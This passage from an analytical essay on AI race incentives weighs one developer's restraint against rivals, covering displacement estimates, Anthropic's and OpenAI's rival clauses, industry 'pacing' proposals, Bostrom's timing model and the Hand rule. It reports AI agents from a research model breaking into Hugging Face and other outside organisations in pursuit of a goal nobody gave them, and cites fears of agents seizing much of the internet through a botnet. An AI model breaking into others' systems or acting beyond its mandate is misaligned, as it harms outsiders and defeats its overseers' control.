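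Fear of regulation can protect outsiders more directly, because they can vote and complain to officials even if they aren't customers. Government pressure worked in the Grok case. But when one developer's accident leads to new rules for the whole industry, its competitors share the burden, so it has too little reason to avoid triggering those rules. Some firms may even welcome common rules, which, according to the Harris School article, can relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

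### Do real developers behave this way?

In all these models, firms' behavior follows from assumptions about what firms want, and those assumptions can fit real developers badly even when the logic is correct. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also estimates the size of each incentive to race, using numbers meant to represent a period of rapid AI progress. These estimates help show which incentive would matter most, but they do not test whether developers respond to it.

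Claims about actual races often rest on little evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company's decision to cut testing pressures others to do the same, until all are less safe and none has gained an advantage. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper includes no measurements of how testing changed.

Guerreiro and colleagues see Project Glasswing as an example of the voluntary trial that their model predicts, and note that people once thought such restraint implausible. The example fits only loosely, because they describe the programme as a way to learn about risks before a wider release, while Anthropic mainly wanted to give defenders time to repair software. The model also ties harm to the number of users, which makes it a poor guide to accidents in training and testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came mostly from a research model with no customers, so a cap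 on users would not have stopped them.

OpenAI's response to that attack partly fits the racing models. Tan predicts that "warning shots" (disasters short of an existential one) will not deter firms from racing. OpenAI did stop parts of its training, which a firm concerned only with speed might not have done. But when it put Astra under stricter rules in August, most of the computing power went to other models within a week, and Anthropic said it had no need to pause.

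The racing models also include the assumption that safety slows development. The Hugging Face breach may be an exception, since monitoring the tests might have delayed OpenAI less than the stoppages that followed did.

A better test would compare how long developers test a model when a competitor is about to release one and when none is. Researchers could also check whether testing gets shorter as more companies catch up with the leaders. Both comparisons would require developers to disclose which tests they planned and which they cut, but a developer that had cut tests to beat a rival would have little reason to say so.

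## Does one developer's restraint help if its rivals carry on?

A developer that keeps racing can claim to do so for the sake of third parties. Suppose the most careful company slows down and the others don't. Its customers move to rivals with weaker safeguards, and it loses the revenue that paid for its safety research. It no longer has the most advanced models to study, and governments have less reason to ask its advice. Third parties face much the same systems as before, but less careful developers now build more of them.

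Anthropic warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Whether one developer's pause would still make third parties safer depends on the kind of harm.

### Displacement

Let $R$ be the harm to third parties that a developer removes from its own operations by holding back. *Displacement*, $d$, is the share of that harm that occurs anyway because users or technical progress move to a rival. The net harm avoided is

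$$R(1-d)$$

Suppose a developer's agents would break into 10 outside organisations during a year of testing, and the developer prevents all 10 break-ins by isolating the tests. No rival's agents attack those organisations instead. But the extra work may slow the developer down, so that a rival wins some of its customers, trains more models and causes an expected 0.2 additional break-ins. Displacement is then 2%, and outsiders suffer 9.8 fewer break-ins. Likewise, if OpenAI had stopped its test in time to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, no other company would have carried out the attack in its place.

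How much harm a developer prevents by blocking misuse of its product depends on how much harm people can still do with rivals' products. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year with a model's help, and its developer blocks them all. If 80 of the attacks succeed anyway with a rival's model, displacement is 80% and the developer has prevented 20. If the rival's model is worse and only 40 succeed, the developer has prevented 60, even if every criminal switched. Estimates of displacement should therefore measure the harm that still occurs rather than the number of users who switch.

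In the Grok case, people who moved to the separate Grok app after X limited image editing could still make sexualised pictures, but this did not reproduce the harm of the pictures appearing in public replies on X.

Displacement can also exceed 100%. If 80 attacks succeed with the rival's model, and the rival spends its new revenue on careless training that leads to 30 more equally severe attacks, outsiders suffer 110 attacks instead of 100. Anthropic's warning that a lone pause could make the world less safe holds only if displacement exceeds 100%. At 80%, restraint achieves little for what the developer gives up, but outsiders are still slightly better off.

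To measure displacement for a real product, researchers would have to follow blocked users to other companies' models. Developers already look for misuse of their own products, but they would need to pool their records to notice the same person using another company's model.

### How long a lead lasts

When only one developer has a capability, displacement starts near zero and rises as others catch up. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks just under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That gap is only a rough measure of Anthropic's lead, because OpenAI may have had similar abilities internally before then and did not define the Critical level by comparison with Mythos.

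Open models matter more for misuse, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. Once an open model can do the same work, a restriction on a closed model stops few determined criminals. Anthropic said in June that many other developers would catch up with Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, its lead, counted from April, is roughly 8 to 14 months.

Suppose a restricted model would have helped with 10 attacks a month. For the first five months, none of those attacks would go ahead using a rival's model, but 80% would afterwards. Over a year, the restriction would prevent 50 attacks in the first five months and 14 in the other seven, or 64 out of 120. If rivals caught up after one month instead of five, it would prevent 32.

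A temporary lead can make restraint worthwhile even if rivals are certain to catch up. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people in this debate tend to treat any pressure as unlimited, and so count a temporary delay as no delay at all. She notes that people have held back other valuable technologies for long periods over safety or ethics. Her examples include human cloning, which countries barely pursue even without an explicit agreement.

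### Precedent, repairs and influence

The formula leaves out some benefits that last after rivals catch up. A software flaw that a defender repairs in the third month is still repaired in the sixth, when criminals can use another company's model to look for it. Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview first for this reason. The benefit depends on how many flaws defenders repair, however, and most of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported still had no known patch by November.

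A developer's restraint can also change what its rivals do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that after a few such messages the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own strategy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise whatever they think will get them hired at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what recruits want.

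Better evidence came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised outside evaluators access like that of its own staff. OpenAI soon made the same promise. But a leading developer can also set a precedent by dropping a safeguard, which gives rivals a better excuse to drop theirs.

A developer that holds back mainly risks losing influence. Amodei argues that a leading company can do more to get others to improve, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". That comment goes further than Amodei's essay, where he says a company that isn't leading can still influence others to some extent.

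Developers that slow down may also lose less influence than they fear. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. According to some of the business research it cites, these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Restraint can also help a company keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without its August pause.

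### How rivals entered Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, did not make its safety commitments conditional on what competitors did. PC Gamer quotes the original statement that the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the company's safety procedures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not implement the required protections before reaching the next capability level. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

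Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations alone. An appendix sets out three situations in which competitors affect its decisions. In version 3.4, effective from 8 July, the terms are:

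| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to them, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
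| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments covers a close race against a careless rival. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

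The promise to delay while in the lead also covers only highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research has helped to double the pace of AI progress. The agents that broke into outside organisations met neither test. Displacement is close to zero for harm like theirs, so the presence of rivals gives Anthropic little reason to show less restraint.

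Anthropic would also struggle to get clear evidence that no competitor is close, since competitors keep their unreleased models secret. The company admits that it will often have to use its best judgement. A delay also shrinks the lead that justifies it. If Anthropic were five months ahead and its rivals kept up their pace, the commitment could produce at most about five months of delay, and less if a lead must be longer than a few weeks to count as "significant".

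Anthropic concedes in its current policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful rivals set the pace, "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who pushed for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

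A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that the earlier text had read as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a "massive" change. Karnofsky is right that no voluntary policy can bind a company forever, but the old wording somewhat constrained Anthropic. To train an inadequately protected model, the company would have had to break its commitment or revise it in public. Under the new wording, it can carry on in a close race without doing either.

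The commitment may soon matter in practice. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. If Anthropic activated the part on automated research, its duty to delay would depend on how far ahead it believes it is.

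### OpenAI's rival clause

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

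The clause drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025). Its conditions are stricter than critics might expect from its opening words, because the check on overall risk in effect lets OpenAI relax a safeguard only if most of the harm it prevents would happen anyway. But OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. In August, it told Axios that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

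Even an honest test of this kind can fail if every developer applies it separately. Suppose five developers' models each help criminals with 20 attacks a year. If one developer blocks its 20, criminals use the other four models for 16 of them, so it prevents only 4. Each developer can then conclude that its own safeguard does little. If all five act together, all 100 attacks stop, because criminals have no other model to use (leaving open models aside). That is five times the 20 attacks that the separate estimates add up to.

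### Proposals to slow down together

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, called this a collective action problem in 2019. They expected companies to cooperate more readily when they trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if everyone cuts corners. They also expected more cooperation when a company loses little if others fail to reciprocate and gains little by cheating.

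According to Axios, all the leading AI companies had signed a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier" by August 2026. Companies could agree to "pacing" without promising to stop. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the word meant developers giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) developed the idea further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted slower progress because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

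Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give permanent outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of the time. He argued that with current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

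A single developer probably cannot provide that much time. If the leader is about five months ahead, a year's delay would put it about seven months behind rivals that kept going, and they would reach the dangerous capabilities first. Amodei's estimate of the time needed is therefore a reason for coordination, at least against dangers that any leading developer could create.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

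### The China argument

In Trump's remark, the race is between countries. On this view, if American companies slow down, Chinese ones take the lead and the rest of the world has to live with their decisions. Amodei accepts part of this. He opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to come with limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wants stronger action against the theft of models and unauthorised *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one.

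The argument is strongest if Chinese developers are close behind and would keep up their pace when American ones slowed. Distillation makes the second condition less likely to hold, because a company that learns from the leader's models improves more slowly when the leader does. Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if China had to advance the frontier by itself. Alberto also believes China is too far behind for pacing to threaten the West's position. These are commentators' judgements, and a government would want the gap measured before relying on them.

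Even if the lead over China is small, protecting it would not justify every risk. A two-week pause in part of one company's training cannot give China a lead of several months, and monitoring a test takes less than two weeks. The argument about China applies mainly to long, industry-wide slowdowns, and is a poor reason to let AI agents act unchecked on other people's computers.

The chip restrictions in Amodei's plan protect the lead that leaves room for caution, but they also give China a reason to distrust the invitation to cooperate. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described his proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The two governments have nevertheless taken a small step together with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

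### Antitrust and the first joint steps

American companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle in the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, which restricts agreements between competitors. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on cooperative research gives only partial protection, so the firm considers government involvement important and new legislation a possible remedy. According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits.

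Critics see the waiver as a way to protect the leading companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for it "a ruse". *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that rules on pacing would burden new companies more than Anthropic, which can afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

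An agreement that fixed every developer's position would benefit whoever was ahead. The danger could still be real, but this is a good reason to let someone other than the leading companies set the limits. Amodei himself thinks regulating all leading US developers would work best, since it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. His November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

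The companies have made the most progress on letting in outside evaluators, which each can do without agreeing with anyone else on how fast to develop AI. Anthropic was working with such evaluators by November, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, encourages similar steps across the industry. Mowshowitz says the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

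The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. It adds that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky co-founded. Evaluators can make a pacing agreement work only if rivals believe their reports, because a company that suspects the others of cheating has little reason to slow down.

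## Who loses when AI is delayed or restricted?

If every developer slowed down together, criminals could not switch to a rival's model, but nor could people with good uses for one. Suppose AI could bring a cancer drug to patients a year earlier. If all developers stopped for that year, some people who would have taken the drug would die before it arrived. Most of them would be third parties too, since they have probably never bought or used the AI systems that would have helped to find it.

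Patients are the most familiar example of people who lose when AI is delayed, but delay also affects people exposed to dangers that AI could reduce. One such danger was a flaw in Brotli. Brotli's developers learned from OpenAI how serious the flaw was.

Restrictions can harm third parties even when development continues. If attackers get a comparable open model before a hospital gets access to Mythos, the hospital's patients may suffer because of a restriction meant to protect the public. Over-refusal can also harm third parties, on a smaller scale.

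How much patients would lose from a delay depends on what limits medical progress. In the comments on *The costs of caution*, one reader accepts that AI could add hundreds of millions of artificial researchers but expects diminishing returns, because the number of researchers is often not the bottleneck. The reader cites the covid vaccine, which scientists designed very quickly but which took most of the following year to test and manufacture. Another reader, who had thought about the question while their wife was dying, still favoured caution.

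### Bostrom's calculation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), makes the most detailed case for counting these losses. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in practically every field. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure, so people could also die because of a delay.

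He counts only the interests of people alive now. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability $x$, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

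This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom therefore calculates life expectancy for a launch after $t$ years:

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

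Here $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before launch, set at 1/40, and $m_1$ is the rate after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400. The initial risk of catastrophe is $p_0$, and $r$ measures how fast safety work reduces it. The first term is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second term multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years a person could then expect to live.

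These are some of the waiting times that maximise life expectancy:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If safety improves slowly, an early launch is often better, because waiting achieves little while people keep dying. If it improves very fast, a short wait is better because the work is soon finished. Long waits make sense when progress is between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

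Bostrom then adds preferences that a real person might have. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, while expecting a much better life after launch shortens it. For someone who discounts each future year by 3%, expects life to be twice as good after launch and is somewhat averse to risk, a 20% initial risk falling by 10% a year justifies waiting 1.1 years. Launching then would still carry a risk of almost 18%.

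In a later version, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In several scenarios, he even favors finishing it sooner than developers otherwise would.

He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also says a pause could go wrong if development moved to less careful countries or the military, or if a temporary ban became permanent. But he finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This kind of pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up.

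### What drives the result

The model overstates how many people die during short delays. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. In the example with a 20% initial risk falling by 10% a year, putting 0.75% into his formula raises the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. That rate is too low for a long delay, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but even at 1.25% the best delay is more than six years.

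The result is just as sensitive to whose interests count. A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the same example for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. They would wait about 11 years instead of 8 months and could still expect to live 1,008 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%, according to the formula.

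Binder (2021) also found, in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, that the acceptable level of risk depends on who is choosing. Humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more. Bostrom himself had argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity more likely to survive.

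Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the discussion that society should not be guided by a view on which human extinction matters only to those who die in it. Bostrom answered that governments also give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and that the view could be one part of a broader morality. Both can be right, because governments may care much less about future people than about voters and still think it terrible for humanity to end. The model leaves out this concern about humanity ending.

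The researcher Jan Kulveit added that living people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as a world they understand or a future for their children. Bostrom replied that love for children is a reason to wait, but love for elderly parents is a reason to move quickly, and that the two might roughly cancel out.

Medicine could also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that a foreseeable breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting up to 50 years, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is. He also doesn't include outcomes worse than death or ask whether everyone would get the new treatments. If only the rich did, very few people would have a life expectancy close to the average in his model.

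In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the case for acceleration "abhorrent" under present circumstances. He was 58 at the time, older than most of the people Bostrom counts, so by Bostrom's reasoning he stood to gain more than most from acceleration.

### Does withholding a cure harm people?

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, Matthew Barnett (2026) objects to letting the possible extinction of humanity outweigh benefits to billions of living people. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, another participant told him that slower medical progress is a forgone benefit rather than a grave harm. Barnett replied that, whatever anyone calls it, somebody who prevents a cure from being developed has harmed him if he dies of cancer.

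The other participant compared a factory whose pollution causes cancer with a scientist who retires a year before discovering the cure. A patient can sue the factory but has no claim on the scientist's labour. Barnett answered that a government that stops AI companies by force resembles someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head.

They disagreed less about a developer that slows itself down. Barnett distinguished between forcibly blocking progress and choosing not to contribute to it, and a voluntary pause is closer to the second. But a developer that breaks into a hospital's computers resembles the factory. A patient who dies without the drug loses just as much from a voluntary delay as from a forced one. Whether the moral difference should count in a developer's decision is a separate question.

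### Lives counted on the road

With self-driving cars, researchers can count both the people harmed by releasing the technology and those harmed by delaying it. In 2017, before any company ran a public driverless taxi service, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND asked in *The Enemy of Good* whether regulators should allow self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver or wait until they were 75% or 90% safer.

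*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, modeled road deaths over several decades under different assumptions about how fast people adopted self-driving cars and how fast the cars improved. In nearly all the short-term scenarios and all the long-term ones, releasing the cars when they were slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were much safer, in some cases hundreds of thousands more. Cars released early prevent some deaths straight away, and engineers can use data from their driving to improve the software.

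The benefit of self-driving cars depends on how widely they are used and how safe they are. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If self-driving cars did a tenth of ordinary driving and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 390 deaths a year. If they were 80% safer, they would prevent about 3,100.

Real driverless cars have since done much better than RAND's minimum. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless trips by Waymo's taxis with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, so people outside the cars benefited too. The researchers work for Waymo and have an interest in the result, but US rules require the company to report its crashes to the federal government, which makes its numbers easier to check than most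 safety claims by AI developers.

These results show how much harm a delay could do now, but they don't justify releasing the cars once they are 10% safer. Waymo expanded city by city after years of tests with people behind the wheel. Its rival Cruise grew quickly in San Francisco, where in October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business the following year. A company that moves too fast can delay the benefits for everyone who would have used its product.

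Even on the road, deaths are hard to measure directly. At the American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would on average cause fewer than one death over the distance in the Waymo study. Researchers therefore rely on less severe crashes, which are common enough to count and have broadly the same causes as fatal ones.

For the largest AI risks, there may be no such series of smaller accidents. Suppose a system saves 1,000 lives a year but also carries a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives a year, ten times the benefit. Yet there is a 99.9% chance that no disaster would happen in ten years, in which case the system's record would include only the lives it saved.

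Regulators were also able to take Cruise's cars off the road after the crash, which limited further harm, but they couldn't recall a dangerous model that thousands of people had downloaded. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) assumes that even research is irreversible, because people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. The comparison with cars therefore supports early use of AI mainly where accidents are frequent enough to measure, limited in size and possible to stop.

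### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists disagree about how society finds out whether a new technology is dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman describe a technology that makes many industries more productive but might cause a disaster. If it does, some industries using it can't switch back to the old one. Slower adoption leaves more industries able to avoid the damage, and each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe.

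Let $q$ be the initial probability that the technology is dangerous. If a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a yearly rate $\lambda$, the probability that it is dangerous after $t$ years without one is

$$q_t = \frac{q\,e^{-\lambda t}}{1-q+q\,e^{-\lambda t}}$$

If $q$ starts at 20% and $\lambda$ is 0.1, ten years without a disaster lower $q$ to about 8%. Society can then adopt the technology more widely. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. This can happen when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, so that progress raises the losses from a disaster as well as the benefits.

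Joshua Gans replies in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) that some harms come to light only when people use the technology, so waiting alone does not reveal them. If only a tenth of the economy uses it and learning is proportional to use, ten years of this limited use provide as much information as one year of full use. In this example, those ten years would reduce the probability of danger only from 20% to about 18%. Gans concludes that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it.

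The two arguments apply to different dangers. If a chatbot gives poor tax advice, people will discover its mistakes as they use it, and its developer can correct them. But if a system can cause a global catastrophe, people might not discover this through use until one happens.

Many AI harms lie between these extremes, and developers can sometimes learn about them without exposing outsiders to them. OpenAI did this with its simulation after the Hugging Face attack, though an isolated test may miss behaviour that appears only in the real world. Developers can learn from real-world use, but that isn't a reason to run avoidable experiments on strangers.

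### Two weeks, three years, one company, everyone

How much the public loses from a delay in AI development depends on how long it postpones the benefits. Pausing model training for two weeks delays a treatment by two weeks only if training, rather than clinical trials or regulatory approval, determines when patients get it. A company that is not the first to produce the necessary model can pause for months without delaying the treatment.

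Suppose that AI will lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, and that a delay in training passes through fully to patients. A halt by all developers then costs 100,000 lives for each year it lasts. For a halt by one developer, assume a 25% chance that it would have been first to make the treatment possible, with the next developer five months behind. These invented figures give the following expected losses:

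| Who stops | Two weeks | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | about 960 lives | about 10,400 lives |
| All developers | about 3,800 lives | 300,000 lives |

The loss from one developer's three-year halt stops growing after five months, when a rival supplies the treatment. So the losses from "a pause" can differ by a factor of more than 300. All four figures are upper limits if trials and approvals absorb part of the delay.

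OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer, which covered only part of its training, was much closer to the top left of the table than to the bottom right. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 2.4 million people die in two weeks, but the pause would have caused that many deaths only if it led to a two-week delay in a technology that would end all deaths.

Displacement applies to benefits as well as harms. If rivals soon offer the same model, restricting one developer's product takes little away from patients and defenders, just as it does little to stop criminals. A critic can't consistently say that a restriction is useless because everyone will get the capability elsewhere and that it deprives the world of that capability. But displacement hardly reduces the benefit of stopping a developer's own agents from breaking into other people's computers, while a rival can still supply most of what the public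 would have gained from the postponed model.

A three-year halt by everyone needs a stronger justification. If it delayed the treatment in the table, 300,000 more people would die. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, the halt would save more lives than that if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all by 0.004 percentage points. But if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived and ended death from disease and old age, as Bostrom hopes, the halt could lead to up to 186 million deaths. It would then have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 2.3 percentage points, roughly 600 times as much.

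## By what rule could a developer decide how much to give up?

Counting the lives a pause would save and the lives lost because of it shows whether people gain overall, but not how much of its own money a developer should give up for other people's safety. A developer might, for example, have to decide whether to pause training at a cost of $100 million to lower the chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm to outsiders. Judges, safety regulators and philosophers have worked out several rules for choices like this, and the rules sometimes lead to different decisions.

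### Weighing the cost against the expected harm

The simplest rule is to give up capability or speed when the loss is smaller than the expected harm it prevents. The best-known statement of this rule comes from a dispute about the *Anna C*, a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, hit a tanker, sprang a leak and sank with a cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the attendant had left 21 hours before the barge broke loose.

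Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability $P$ that the barge would break away, the injury $L$ that would result and the burden $B$ of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault if

$$B < PL$$

Hand put no numbers into the formula, and he counted burdens other than money. He wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", but held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

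A precaution rarely removes a risk entirely, so economists compare its cost with the *reduction* in expected harm:

$$B < \Delta P \times L$$

Here $\Delta P$ is the fall in the probability of an accident. The $100 million pause breaks even when $\Delta P$ is $100 million divided by $10 billion, or one percentage point, so the developer should be indifferent if the pause lowers the chance of the accident from 5% to 4%. The original formula would wrongly justify a pause costing almost $500 million, because $PL$ is 5% of $10 billion.

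The value of a precaution also depends on what other people have done. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, imagine a 10% chance of a $1,000 accident. The person who might cause it can prevent it for $60, and the potential victim can halve the risk for $40. If the victim does nothing, the $60 precaution saves an expected $100. But if the victim has already spent $40, the $60 precaution saves only $50 and no longer seems worthwhile. Precautions and expected losses then total $90, when the $60 precaution alone would have prevented the accident.

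AI developers could exploit the same problem. If thousands of website owners buy defences against stray agents, isolating the agents looks less valuable to the developer, even though isolation would have protected everyone for less money.

### When nobody knows the probability

The developer in the example would struggle to estimate $\Delta P$, because no record exists of many similar pauses and accidents. If reasonable estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, the rule gives these results:

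| Reduction in the chance of the accident | Expected harm avoided | Cost of the pause divided by harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $10 million | 10 |
| 1 percentage point | $100 million | 1 |
| 10 percentage points | $1 billion | 0.1 |

A developer that wants to carry on can apply the rule correctly by choosing the top row, and a critic can do so by choosing the bottom one.

Averaging the estimates helps if someone can say how likely each one is. Suppose the developer's best analysis gives 0.1 points, but it accepts a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 10 points. The average is

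$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.09$$

percentage points, which is worth $109 million, so the pause is just worth its cost. If the chance of being wrong is 5%, the pause is worth only about $60 million and fails. The developer's doubt about its own analysis therefore matters much more than the analysis itself. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* makes a similar point about the public, for whom the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of a technology's risk.

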